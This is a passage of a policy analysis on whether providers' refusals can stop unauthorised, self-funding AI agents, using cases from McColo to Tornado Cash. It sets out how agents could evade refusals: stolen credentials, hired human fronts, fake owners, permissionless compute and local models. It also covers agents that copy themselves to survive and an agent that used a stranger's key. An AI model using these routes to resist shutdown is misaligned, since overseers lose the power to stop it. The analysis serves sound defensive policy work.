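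The fall in spam did not last, though estimates of the recovery differ. The security firms Symantec and MessageLabs said spam was back to two-thirds of its old level within two weeks (Scoop, *Spam Levels Rise Again, Post-McColo*, 2008). Google reported in January 2009 that spam had risen 156 per cent since the drop, which would put it at about 77 per cent of the old level. A German email company said spam had fully recovered by the first week of February, according to a press release in Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009), while Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) put the full recovery in the second half of March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) found reductions in 87 per cent of the regions that sent spam, but also that the total had returned to its earlier level.

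If spam recovered steadily over 12 to 18 weeks, the disconnection prevented as much spam as the botnets would otherwise have sent in four to six weeks. It prevented less if spam came back as fast as Symantec said. Either way, it prevented a lot of spam for an action that only required two companies to drop one customer.

The botnets' controllers also got help when McColo briefly came back online through the Swedish network TeliaSonera on Saturday 15 November (Kirk, 2008, *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet*). The security firm FireEye thought that thousands of infected computers had connected to a new control centre in Russia that weekend, according to eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies*. An AI agent that relies on a model company would need only a few seconds of access to its old server, because it has to copy only small text files.

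Google also saw signs that spammers had learned from the episode and were building sturdier botnets that each sent less spam, or running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. Spamhaus adds that any police investigation of McColo's customers would probably have lost track of them.

### Hosts that expect to lose servers

After McColo, criminal hosting became harder to disconnect. "Bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly accept abusive customers, used to run their own networks, and other companies could block a whole network at once. *Under the shadow of sunshine* describes how these hosts began reselling servers from ordinary providers instead, which mixed their customers with those providers' other customers.

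The best evidence on this trade comes from MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the records police seized, which went back to 2011. MaxiDed ran a marketplace where merchants offered servers from 394 ordinary hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse they would allow. It took 20 per cent of each sale. Servers on which merchants allowed abuse cost 40 to 54 per cent more than similar ones on which they did not.

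MaxiDed could not stop the original host from shutting down a server, so its customers paid in advance for short periods and moved when they had to. When a host found and closed an abusive server, the customer lost the rest of a short lease.

At the same markup, an agent would pay €56 to €62 a month for a server like the shopkeeper's €40 one. That is not much for a host that doesn't ask who its customers are, as long as the agent can find and pay one.

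MaxiDed was more vulnerable than its customers. It took in $3.4 million over seven years, but Noroozian and colleagues put its profit at well under $280,000, so even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. They also found that pressure on its payment methods had disrupted it until a shift to cryptocurrency made that pressure less effective. Police eventually closed the marketplace, which refusals by individual hosts had failed to do.

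### Raising the price of fake accounts

Companies have also tried to stop people registering accounts in bulk to sell to spammers. Google (2015) reported that it had made fake Google accounts 30 to 40 per cent more expensive on the black market by studying what these sellers needed.

Security researchers had earlier spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers. They identified patterns in how the sellers had registered the accounts and helped Twitter find and suspend millions more. Immediately afterwards, 90 per cent of the further accounts they bought were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later the figure had fallen to 50 per cent.

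The accounts had cost about four cents each. A 40 per cent price rise matters to a spammer who needs 100,000 accounts, but an extra two cents would hardly matter to an agent that needs one. The agent would also leave none of the patterns that identified the bulk sellers.

### WikiLeaks and its donations

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing confidential cables from US embassies. No court had found the publication illegal, but within weeks Amazon stopped hosting the site, another company stopped serving its domain name, and PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Western Union and Bank of America stopped handling its donations. Amazon cited its terms of service and denied acting because of a government inquiry, although a senator's staff had contacted it about the site.

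The hosting refusals achieved very little. WikiLeaks moved to European hosts and a Swiss domain name within days, and supporters put up more than a thousand copies of the site.

The payment refusals hurt WikiLeaks far more. In October 2011 it said it had lost 95 per cent of its revenue, with monthly donations down from more than €100,000 in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000. These are its own figures, from a fundraising campaign, and donations would probably have fallen anyway after the worldwide attention the cables brought it in late 2010. But it suspended publication for a time, and it had few good alternatives because Visa and Mastercard reached most of its donors.

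The refusals began to fail in court. DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, began taking card payments through the processor Valitor in July 2011, but Valitor cut off the service within a day. In 2012 a court ordered Valitor to restore it or pay a fine of 800,000 krónur, roughly $6,800, for each day of delay. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2013, in the breach-of-contract decision mentioned earlier. In 2019 a lower court awarded about $10 million in damages.

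Valitor also appears in McCoy and colleagues' data as the processor of four test orders placed with online pharmacies. The comparison shows that a refusal may have little to do with the harm a customer causes.

WikiLeaks survived the refusals. It accepted donations in Bitcoin from June 2011, and in 2012 it found a French foundation that could take card donations. In the meantime, it published millions of emails from a private intelligence company.

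### When the law ordered the refusal

A binding mandate might work better, because it reaches companies that would not refuse a customer by choice. The US Treasury tried one on 8 August 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool users' deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match them with later withdrawals. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash. Its website went offline and GitHub removed its code.

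Chainalysis, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 68 per cent in the next 30 days. But its core programs kept running, because nobody, including the developers, could alter or stop them. Many of the companies that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks left out transactions involving Tornado Cash. By November, companies doing this helped produce nearly 80 per cent of new blocks, so users had to wait a little longer for a block that would include their transactions.

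Deposits reached about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023, according to the data company Flipside Crypto. Higher cryptocurrency prices explain part of the increase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable programs were not anyone's property, so the Treasury had exceeded its power by sanctioning them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

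The EU sanctioned the hosting company Stark Industries on 20 May 2025 over its role in Russian cyberattacks, but news of the plan had come out on 8 May. By 16 May, Stark's owners had transferred one of its network identifiers to a new company, and on 29 May the business took a new name under a Dutch firm, according to webhosting.today (2026). KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) identified a second Dutch host, central to the network, that the sanctions had missed. Recorded Future (2025) concluded that regional sanctions were not enough without cross-border cooperation, and noted that RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, had not meaningfully intervened. KrebsOnSecurity reported in May 2026 that, a year after the sanctions, Dutch authorities had seized 800 servers and arrested the co-owners of two hosting companies that had taken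 over Stark's equipment.

Sanctions had some of the same weaknesses as voluntary refusals. They reduced the use of Tornado Cash but could not shut it down, because the program had no operator. In Stark's case, the operator and his partners had time to move.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Concentration of suppliers | Cost of replacement | Quality of identification | Persistence of enforcement | Result |
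|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit software sellers | A few banks | Days or weeks, and lost revenue | Good, through test purchases | Complaints against every seller and each new account | Most reportedly closed |
| Online pharmacies | A few banks | Days or weeks, and lost revenue | Good at first, then harder as sellers screened buyers | Patchy | Most changed banks and continued |
| McColo's botnets | One host with two connections | Up to two weeks for some botnets, longer for others | Good, after years of complaints | One disconnection, repeated once | Spam fell by about two-thirds, then recovered within months |
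| MaxiDed's customers | 394 hosts | The price of another server | Poor, because resellers hid them | Each host acted alone | They continued until police closed MaxiDed |
| WikiLeaks' donations | A few payment companies | A year or more for card payments | Certain | More than two years | Income reportedly fell by 95%, but publication continued |
| Tornado Cash (binding sanction) | None for the programs, a few for the website | Nothing to replace, as the programs kept running | Exact blockchain addresses | 31 months | Use fell by about two-thirds, then partly recovered |

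Refusals seem most likely to succeed when suppliers are hard to replace and enforcement persists. Concentration among suppliers is a weaker predictor by itself. McColo had only two connections to the internet, but the botnets' controllers could rent servers elsewhere. Identifying the target is necessary but not sufficient, since everyone knew which programs belonged to Tornado Cash.

The two groups of counterfeit sellers provide the best evidence on persistence. They used many of the same banks and faced similar costs when they had to move, but brand owners pursued the software sellers more thoroughly, and those sellers fared worse. Six cases are too few to settle whether persistence matters, and researchers tend to study dramatic episodes. Persistence may also be partly a result of success, because companies are more likely to continue a campaign that is working.

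WikiLeaks fits this explanation worst. It could not easily replace card payments, and the companies refused it for more than two years, so by this explanation it should have closed. It did not close, probably because it needed money much less than the counterfeiters did. Their shops had no reason to exist if they could not take payments, but WikiLeaks could publish on a small budget with reserves, volunteers and free copies of its site. The effect of a refusal must also depend on how badly the target needs what it has lost.

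An agent on a €40 server is more like WikiLeaks in this respect. If it has savings, it can go without income for months. It constantly needs a server and a model, but it can replace a small server or an access key quickly, as MaxiDed's customers replaced theirs. An agent that runs its own large model would find it harder to move.

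## Where do refusals fail to hold?

An agent that one company refuses may still get what it needs by finding a provider that accepts it, using somebody else's account, having a person act for it, using a service that no operator controls, or running its own model on its own hardware. In each case, other companies may be able to refuse it.

### One host out of twenty

If an agent applies to 20 hosting companies, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing it, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The agent therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of finding a host. To bring that down to 5 per cent, every company would have to refuse about 99.7 per cent of the time.

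If all 20 hosts instead act on one equally accurate shared signal, such as a common list, they all refuse or all accept, so the agent's chance of being accepted falls to 5 per cent.

| How the hosts decide | Chance that the agent finds a host |
|---|---|
| All 20 decide independently | 1 − 0.95^20, about 64% |
| Ten share one signal and ten decide independently | 1 − 0.95^11, about 43% |
| All 20 share one signal | 5% |
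| Any of these, plus one host that accepts everyone | 100% |

The calculation assumes that the agent can apply to every host, that applying costs almost nothing and that any of the servers would do. Real hosts probably fall between the first row and the third, because an invented name that passes one host's checks may pass the same checks elsewhere. The 5 per cent figure also assumes that the agent has only one identity. If it can return under new names, and each is assessed afresh, 20 names give it the same 64 per cent chance as 20 independent hosts. A shared signal is therefore more useful if it is tied to something hard to replace, such as a verified principal.

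Sharing a signal harms customers whom it flags by mistake. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 1 per cent of legitimate customers. If the hosts' errors are independent, a customer refused by one host can apply to another, and the chance that all 20 refuse is practically zero. If the hosts share a signal with the same error rate, 1,000 out of every 100,000 legitimate customers cannot rent from any of them until somebody corrects the error.

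The last row of the table applies no matter how strict the other hosts are. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) uses the term "permissionless compute" for computation that anyone can buy without an account or the consent of a company or government. Its examples are Venice.ai, which accepts cryptocurrency for access to openly published models, and Phala, a cloud network. But Venice.ai is permissionless only under its current policy, because its operator could start checking customers at any time.

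A provider that accepts everyone still depends on suppliers for machines, an internet connection and a way to receive money. Any of those suppliers can refuse it, as McColo's two network companies did, but this also harms the provider's legitimate customers. The 100 per cent figure covers only the service that the provider sells, so an agent that has found a host that will accept it may still need a model from somewhere else.

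### An account that belongs to someone else

An agent that uses a customer's existing account doesn't have to apply for its own. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents that copy themselves, gives a harmless example in which a woman tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her cloud login to rent a server and start the copy. The hosting company would have received the same order if the agent had done this without her asking.

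An agent can also get a stranger's credentials without breaking into any system. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. One accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the key.

Sign-up checks and shared lists don't stop an agent that uses other people's accounts, but the spending limits and confirmation requests described earlier still can, and the account holder can cancel the credential. The agent therefore has to keep finding new accounts, and each search gives someone another chance to notice it.

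### A person who fronts for the agent

Some people might open accounts for an agent out of sympathy, and others for money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to RentaHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. A hired worker may not know who the customer is or what the account is for.

In a thought experiment, *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) invent a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir, and then look for ways to defeat it. In their final attack, an agent assembles a false owner from purchased credentials and hired workers, names a false heir and in effect inherits itself, with all its paperwork in order. Hu and Fangting point out that the more a verified identity entitles someone to do, the greater the incentive to fake one. They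 do not claim that any agent has carried out such an attack.

Identity checks still help against a front because they give the provider a real person to question, bill or sue. Some fronts will give up when the first large bill arrives. A provider can also limit how many accounts each verified person may hold. If the limit is one, 100 agents need 100 fronts, any of whom could change their mind or report the arrangement.

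A person acting as a front for an agent becomes its principal if they know what it is doing, permit it and answer for it. The provider then has the ordinary customer it wanted.

### A service that nobody can refuse

Some programs on a blockchain have no operator, which is why Tornado Cash's core programs kept running under sanctions. Others let users exchange or lend digital currencies. People usually reach these programs through an identifiable company's website, which has terms of service. *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cahill, explains that an AI agent can send its instructions straight to the program and never see those terms. Bypassing the website was always possible, but until recently it was complicated enough that mainly large trading firms did it.

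Cahill also looked at the terms for the main interfaces to seven leading protocols. At least six reserved a right to suspend users, often only for security risks or automated behaviour, and one defined "AI agent" and tried to make a person or company responsible for it. Suspension from an interface does not affect an agent that uses the protocol without going through the interface.

Even the direct route depends on companies, however. An agent typically needs a node, a computer that relays its instructions to the blockchain, and may also use a commercial wallet or price service. Each can have its own terms of use. Hu and Fangting likewise expect control to move to the edges of the blockchain, where websites can delist an agent, stablecoin issuers can freeze its coins and data suppliers can refuse it.

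These programs can hold and move money, but a blockchain is far too slow and expensive to run a large language model, so the agent still needs machines that somebody owns. Some of those machines, including those in Phala's network, have a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor whose contents the owner cannot read or change. This protects the agent's keys and instructions, but the owner can still switch the machine off. If the agent can move between many such machines, it stops only when all their owners refuse it, so the arithmetic for the 20 hosts applies again.

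### An agent with its own model or hardware

One of the six OpenLife agents, nyx, ran on a local copy of Gemma 4, an openly published Google model with 26 billion parameters. The parameters take up 52 gigabytes at two bytes each, but 13 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, which fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. No model company can cut off an agent like this, and it does not have to rent thirteen GPUs.

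An agent running on an openly published model may not be able to do very much. In early 2026, the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* judged that only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents, but expected openly published models to reach that level. It treats an agent that runs on such a model, across machines that no single company controls, as the hardest to shut down.

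A host can still refuse an agent that rents hardware to run its open model. If the hardware is in someone's home or office, the owner can unplug it. An owner whose computer has been taken over has good reason to do that once warned, but if the owner supports the agent, only the internet provider and the electricity supplier can cut it off without a binding mandate.

A machine that draws 400 watts around the clock uses 288 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, which costs only about $58 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Refusals can still limit what an agent does even if they cannot stop it from running, because an agent with no email account, payment account or domain name can do little outside its own machine.

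### When refusal costs more than the agent earns

Refusal can also stop an agent without blocking anything, if the agent has to pay its own way and each replacement costs it more. Qu and colleagues express the condition for survival as a formula:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected income over a period such as a month. Its costs are model use (C_inf), other tools (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), transaction fees (C_tx) and failed attempts (C_retry). Refusals can raise any of these costs and can also lower the income.

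The table gives a hypothetical monthly budget. In the second column, the agent replaces every service it loses.

| Monthly budget | No refusals | Refusals, all of which the agent gets around |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $40 | $60 |
| Model use | $240 | $288 |
| Tools and payment fees | $20 | $38 |
| Balances lost when accounts close | $0 | $40 |
| **Total cost** | **$300** | **$426** |
| **Income** | **$360** | **$324** |
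| **Result** | **$60 surplus** | **$102 deficit** |

The server costs 50 per cent more, within the range of MaxiDed's mark-ups. The other figures are assumptions: a reseller charges 20 per cent extra for the model, fees rise, two accounts close with $20 in each, and the agent loses three days' income out of 30 while it moves. The agent gets around every refusal, but with $400 in savings it still runs out of money in just under four months.

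The result is sensitive to prices. If model use cost half as much, the agent in the second column would have a $42 surplus despite all the refusals. Qu and colleagues report that running costs are falling quickly, and cite a model whose developer says it costs about $1 an hour to run. Running it continuously for 30 days would cost $720, so the agent in the first column could afford to be active only a third of the time.

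The model also covers only agents that pay their own bills. A hijacked account costs the agent nothing, an agent whose owner has died can spend the owner's remaining balance, and a supporter can top up a wallet indefinitely. Refusals may also remove an agent's honest income first, because a scam needs no account on a freelancing site. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may drift into fraud if fraud pays better.

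### What happened when agents had to earn their keep

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can obtain the resources it needs to run and keep operating without human involvement. They describe four levels. At the first, a sponsor provides the accounts and computing. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host or account, so a refusal there can stop it however much money it has. At the third, it copies itself to new hosts faster than those hosts shut it down. At the fourth, it also changes its own methods and code as conditions change.

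They argue that the components for all four levels already exist, but accept that no fully self-sovereign agent does. Their evidence on earnings is thin. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test, an agent called Manus completed 2.5 per cent of real freelance projects to an acceptable standard, though models have improved since. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That rate would comfortably cover the hypothetical budget above, but one week of unaudited income does not show that it would last.

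In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues gave six agents a starting balance of $600 and let them run until it was gone. None earned enough to continue, so from 9 May the researchers paid them an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on day 85, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. This was the first income any of the agents had earned outside a task the researchers had set.

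A blog post in sami's name, *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, gives different figures, including a budget of $30 a day, twice the paper's allowance. In both accounts, income covered only a tiny part of the cost.

Masumori and colleagues blame the low earnings on both the agents and their surroundings. The agents were poor at finding useful work, although the same models perform well when someone gives them a task. They also had almost no way to earn online, because phone checks, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to exclude software) and sign-up forms are designed for human users. Ordinary checks may therefore already be reducing what an unauthorised agent could earn. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the OpenLife agents had people to open accounts for them and still made almost nothing.

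The researchers also helped the agents by removing a default instruction against self-preservation and acquiring resources, and by adding software to help them plan. But the experiment used models from the first half of 2026, and more capable ones have come out since.

### Spore.fun and its token buyers

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is an experiment in which agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and compete to survive. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) attributes it to Marvin Tong of the Phala Network and describes its rules. Each agent has a token that people can trade. When an agent's tokens are worth $500,000 in total, the agent may create two "children". Holders of the parent's token vote on what the children will be like.

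This system has been run. Hu and Fangting report that some agents survived and others died out, that agents exploited quirks of the platform, and that descendants came to behave differently from their parents. They cite an earlier study from Hu's own research, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Spore.fun agents ultimately get their money from people who buy their tokens, often in the hope that the price will rise, so the project does not show that an agent can support itself by selling something useful. A valuation of $500,000 is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens, and the agent could not sell them all at that price. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents of this type depend on a single source of income, typically "meme coins", which makes them vulnerable to changes in platform policy. The agents also attract buyers through social-media accounts, which an ordinary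 company can suspend.

### What Automaton still buys from ordinary companies

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source agent program that its developers call "the first AI that can earn its own existence". A person installs it, names the agent and writes its first instructions. The program creates a cryptocurrency wallet and obtains a key to Conway Cloud, which sells servers, model access and domain names for stablecoins. The agent switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with enough money can pay for a copy of itself.

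Conway Cloud's developers say it requires no human account. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports that it requires no identity check either, but that nobody has yet verified whether it works at any meaningful scale. People have run the software. Tiphis' *Surviving as an AI Agent* is written in the voice of an agent that claims to have spent more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. Another user reported that an Automaton agent completed 276 goals in 14 days, spent $39.26 on model use and earned nothing. Both are self-reports, and neither shows an agent earning enough to cover its own costs.

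Automaton also depends on ordinary companies more than its slogan suggests. The models on offer include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, whose weights Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published. Conway Cloud must therefore get access from those companies or from a reseller, and they could withdraw it. Conway Cloud's creator writes of buying more physical servers, which need a building, power and an internet connection. Conway Cloud must have accounts with all these suppliers, directly or through someone else, even though the agent may have none. If the model companies refused Conway Cloud, every agent there would lose those models, including agents whose owners had done nothing wrong. The agents could still use Kimi K2.5, an openly published model that Conway Cloud also offers.

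Most of the agents in these three projects are authorised, because someone started them on purpose and let them spend the money. They matter here because that person may lose interest or die. An Automaton agent that covered its costs would then have no owner and would never run out of money.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to Conway's project soon after it appeared. According to Bankless, he thinks agents that lengthen the "feedback loop between humans and AI" are a step in the wrong direction, and that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI. The developer Nader Dabit replied that cryptocurrency has always advanced through strange experiments whose value nobody saw at first.

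Buterin's concern also applies to refusal. A host that suspects an agent of exceeding its instructions can ask the principal only if someone is still paying attention. Conway Research gives each agent's creator full rights to audit it, but these are little help if the creator never uses them. Dabit's point is a reason to allow experiments, and OpenLife shows that researchers can run such an experiment while monitoring the agents and keeping the power to stop them. Buterin cannot keep an agent off Ethereum, so he has to persuade the people who build and host such agents.

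### Does partial refusal favour the best evaders?

If providers shut down the agents that are easiest to catch, those that remain will be harder to catch on average. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents that copy themselves would evolve, because their text files change as they work and the versions that survive best make the most copies. Half-finished antibiotic treatment raises a similar worry, since it can leave the resistant bacteria to multiply.

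Suppose 100 agents are running, 90 of them easy to catch and 10 hard. Each month, providers shut down 95 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, and each survivor then makes one copy of itself. After a month there are 9 easy agents and 16 hard ones. After five months there are about 105 agents, practically all of them hard to catch.

Without any refusals, the original 100 agents would have doubled five times, to 3,200, of which 320 would be hard to catch. Refusals have made the average agent harder to catch, but they have also left fewer agents overall, both easy and hard to catch.

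Partial refusal can backfire only if the easy agents were limiting the number of hard ones. Suppose there is only enough income for 100 agents, perhaps because they compete for the same badly paid work or the same scam victims. Without refusals, there are still 90 easy agents and 10 hard ones after five months. With refusals, hard agents replace the easy ones, and all 100 are hard by then.

To persist, the hard agents must also copy themselves faster than providers shut them down, which is the condition for Qu and colleagues' third level. In the example, even the hard agents would gradually die out if each survivor made fewer than one copy every four months. Each new copy would need a server and a model, and none of the OpenLife agents earned enough to cover its own costs.

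Finally, the agents must differ in ways that affect whether providers catch them, and their copies must inherit those differences. Copies inherit them easily because each starts with its parent's text files. But copies that use the same model have mostly the same abilities, so changing the files can improve them only so much. If the company that provides their model learns to recognise one of them, it may be able to recognise them all.

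There is no good evidence yet that all these conditions hold anywhere. Spore.fun has had several generations of agents, but its rules reward a high token price and let token holders shape the offspring. These rules favour agents that are good at appealing to investors, which is a different skill from avoiding a host's checks.

Even without evolution, agents can get better at avoiding refusals by learning from one another. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had described in public messages. The OpenLife agents warned each other about a fraudulent job site, and agents could share notes about hosts in the same way. People who run harmful software also learn. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions Emotet, a malware network that police from eight countries disrupted in 2021 and that was spreading again within a year.

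Both learning and selection give providers a reason to act early and thoroughly. If providers close the accounts of only nine out of ten related agents, the tenth can copy itself and start again, and it may have a record of what happened to the others.

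## Would a lawful route work better than refusal alone?

A provider that closes suspicious accounts quickly will also close some that belong to honest customers. These customers still have work for their agents, and if they have no approved way to send one, some will let it pass for a person. Unauthorised agents are then harder to spot because many honest customers' agents also pass for people.

The case for combining refusal with a lawful route is that fewer legitimate customers are turned away. A lawful route here means a registration or credential that an honest principal can get quickly and cheaply. In the earlier sign-up example, a rule against agents without credentials turned away far fewer legitimate customers once nearly all agents had credentials.

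Some forms of refusal work without a lawful route. For example, a host can cancel a stolen key whether or not any agent has a credential. But general rules against unidentified agents work only if a lawful route exists, because otherwise they mostly affect honest customers.

### A company that humans own and AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A-corps would need a public registry that does not exist yet, but Wyoming and Tennessee already let organisations governed partly through software register as legal entities.

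The proposal addresses the difficulty of working out which AI did what. In the paper's opening story, a man's AI assistant offers to speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision. If every action had carried an A-corp's credential, investigators could have traced each action to one company and its owner without counting the agents.

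Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to discipline the AI systems inside them. An agent needs money and compute to achieve its goals, so it should be reluctant to share the company's keys with another agent that might waste them. A-corps that share keys with the wrong agents would run out of money. This prediction is about capable agents, and current ones may not manage money well enough for it to hold, since the OpenLife agents spent far more than they earned.

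### From registration to removal

Suppose the shopkeeper registers an A-corp and puts $500 into it. The registry records the shopkeeper as owner, gives the company a number and stores its public key. A later change of owner takes effect only when the registry records it. The shopkeeper gives the private key to an AI manager, which can issue helper agents narrower permissions, each with a spending limit and an expiry date.

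When a shopkeeper's agent orders a $40 server, the host checks its signature against the registry, which should take a fraction of a second. The registry could also list what each key authorises, such as committing a company to at most $10,000 in one market until a given date. If the shopkeeper's key authorises only price requests, the order fails. Checking these limits would catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, which a signed web request alone cannot do.

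Arbel and colleagues say the host would not normally need to learn the owner's name, just as a shop doesn't need to know who holds a valid card. This seems to conflict with their demand for public disclosure of ownership. The registry might need a restricted section for names.

Now suppose the agent uses the server to attack a bakery's website and causes $20,000 of damage. The bakery can sue the A-corp, which can't argue that a helper agent exceeded its authority, because anything done with the company's credential counts as the company's own act. But the shopkeeper, as owner, has limited liability, so the bakery may get only the company's $500. To recover the rest from the shopkeeper, the bakery would have to show, for example, that the shopkeeper ordered the attack, created the agent negligently or gave the company too little money for its activities.

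Arbel and colleagues want courts to be ready to hold owners liable in such cases, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. A host could protect itself sooner by requiring a minimum balance or insurance. The strict rule on credentials would also seem to bind an A-corp to orders placed with a stolen key, at least until it cancels the key.

The proposal is least developed on how an A-corp would lose its registration. Arbel and colleagues write that the law could confiscate a misaligned A-corp's assets and extinguish it, but they do not specify a procedure. The procedure could follow ordinary company law, under which the company stops making new contracts, pays its creditors and returns what is left to its owner. A registrar could first mark the A-corp as suspended, so that hosts refuse new orders while the owner contests the decision.

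An ownerless agent could not honestly register, because it has no human owner to name, but it could recruit someone to pose as its owner or steal an existing company's key. An A-corp whose owner dies would stay on the register until somebody noticed, so the registrar should ask each owner to confirm the record every year.

### Recognising an A-corp from another country

An A-corp registered in Delaware might deal with companies in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose mutual recognition, under which each country accepts A-corps from any other country that meets minimum standards. They model this on the Basel Accords, which coordinate banking rules, and the Hague conventions on private international law. They expect agreement to take time, but think large economies could start alone and give others a reason to follow.

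The most important minimum standard is an identifiable human owner. Without that requirement, the translation company in the earlier example, which no human owned or directed, could register in a lax state and use its certificate everywhere else. A participating state would also need a way to stop accepting another state's registrations, ideally one company at a time, as port inspectors do with ships. Domestic law could still be an obstacle. For example, Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would conflict with the idea of an A-corp.

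### Would providers demand credentials anyway?

A business that gives credit wants to know whom it can sue. Arbel and colleagues accept that this would create considerable demand for A-corps, and they expect sellers of compute to prefer customers whose contracts they can enforce. No law would be needed if these commercial incentives were enough.

They think refusal alone would fall short for four reasons. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the car. A dishonest agent may present false credentials. Some businesses, such as money launderers, want untraceable customers. Others would rather not ask who their customers are, because checks cost money and a seller that knows nothing is harder to blame.

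They therefore want the law eventually to require agents that take significant actions to act through a registered A-corp, and to require businesses that deal with agents to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. People acting for themselves would face no new checks.

A rough calculation shows where market pressure would be enough. Suppose that demanding a credential drives away 2 per cent of legitimate customers.

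| | $40 server, paid by card | Thirteen GPUs, billed after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from each legitimate customer | $100 | $3,000 |
| Cost of the demand, per sign-up | $2 | $60 |
| Loss from each customer who doesn't pay | $55, including a $15 fee | $23,400 |
| Share of bad customers at which the demand pays off | About 1 in 27 | About 1 in 390 |

The profits and the fee are assumptions, but the gap between the two cases is wide. A company that rents out GPUs on credit has good reason to ask for credentials even if no law requires it, but a host that sells cheap servers does not, unless it attracts an unusual number of thieves.

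The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, which costs the host nothing. If one unidentified customer in 1,000 caused $5,000 of damage to outsiders and the host had to pay for it, the expected cost would be $5 per sign-up, and demanding a credential would be profitable even for the $40 server. Arbel and colleagues' case for a legal duty is therefore strongest for small accounts. But the lighter version of their scheme would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, so it might leave out cheap hosting.

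Private companies could make hosts bear these costs without a statute. Card networks got banks to drop counterfeiters by threatening the banks with fines under private contracts. An insurer or a large supplier could put similar pressure on hosts, if it had a reason to.

### Would an agent with rights have less reason to break the rules?

An A-corp belongs to its human owner. In a separate argument, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving some future AI systems rights of their own. They aim to prevent a catastrophic conflict between AI systems and people, and their argument runs as follows:

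1. Some future AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's and will anticipate how people respond. They will be strong enough to resist control, but not sure of winning.
2. The law treats an AI system as property. Its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and the state will support the owner.
3. Each side therefore expects the other to try to disable it, and does better by attacking first.
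4. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down.
5. A promise not to delete it is hard to believe, because people would often profit from breaking the promise.
6. Trade benefits both sides, and courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time.
7. If an AI can make contracts, keep what it earns and sue those who damage it, both sides gain more from continued trade than from an attack.

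The third step is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with these payoffs, the AI's first:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AI and people each score higher by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

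Contracts add a small trading game that the two sides can repeat. Each trade earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 points a successful surprise attack would bring. Mutual attack remains possible if each side expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

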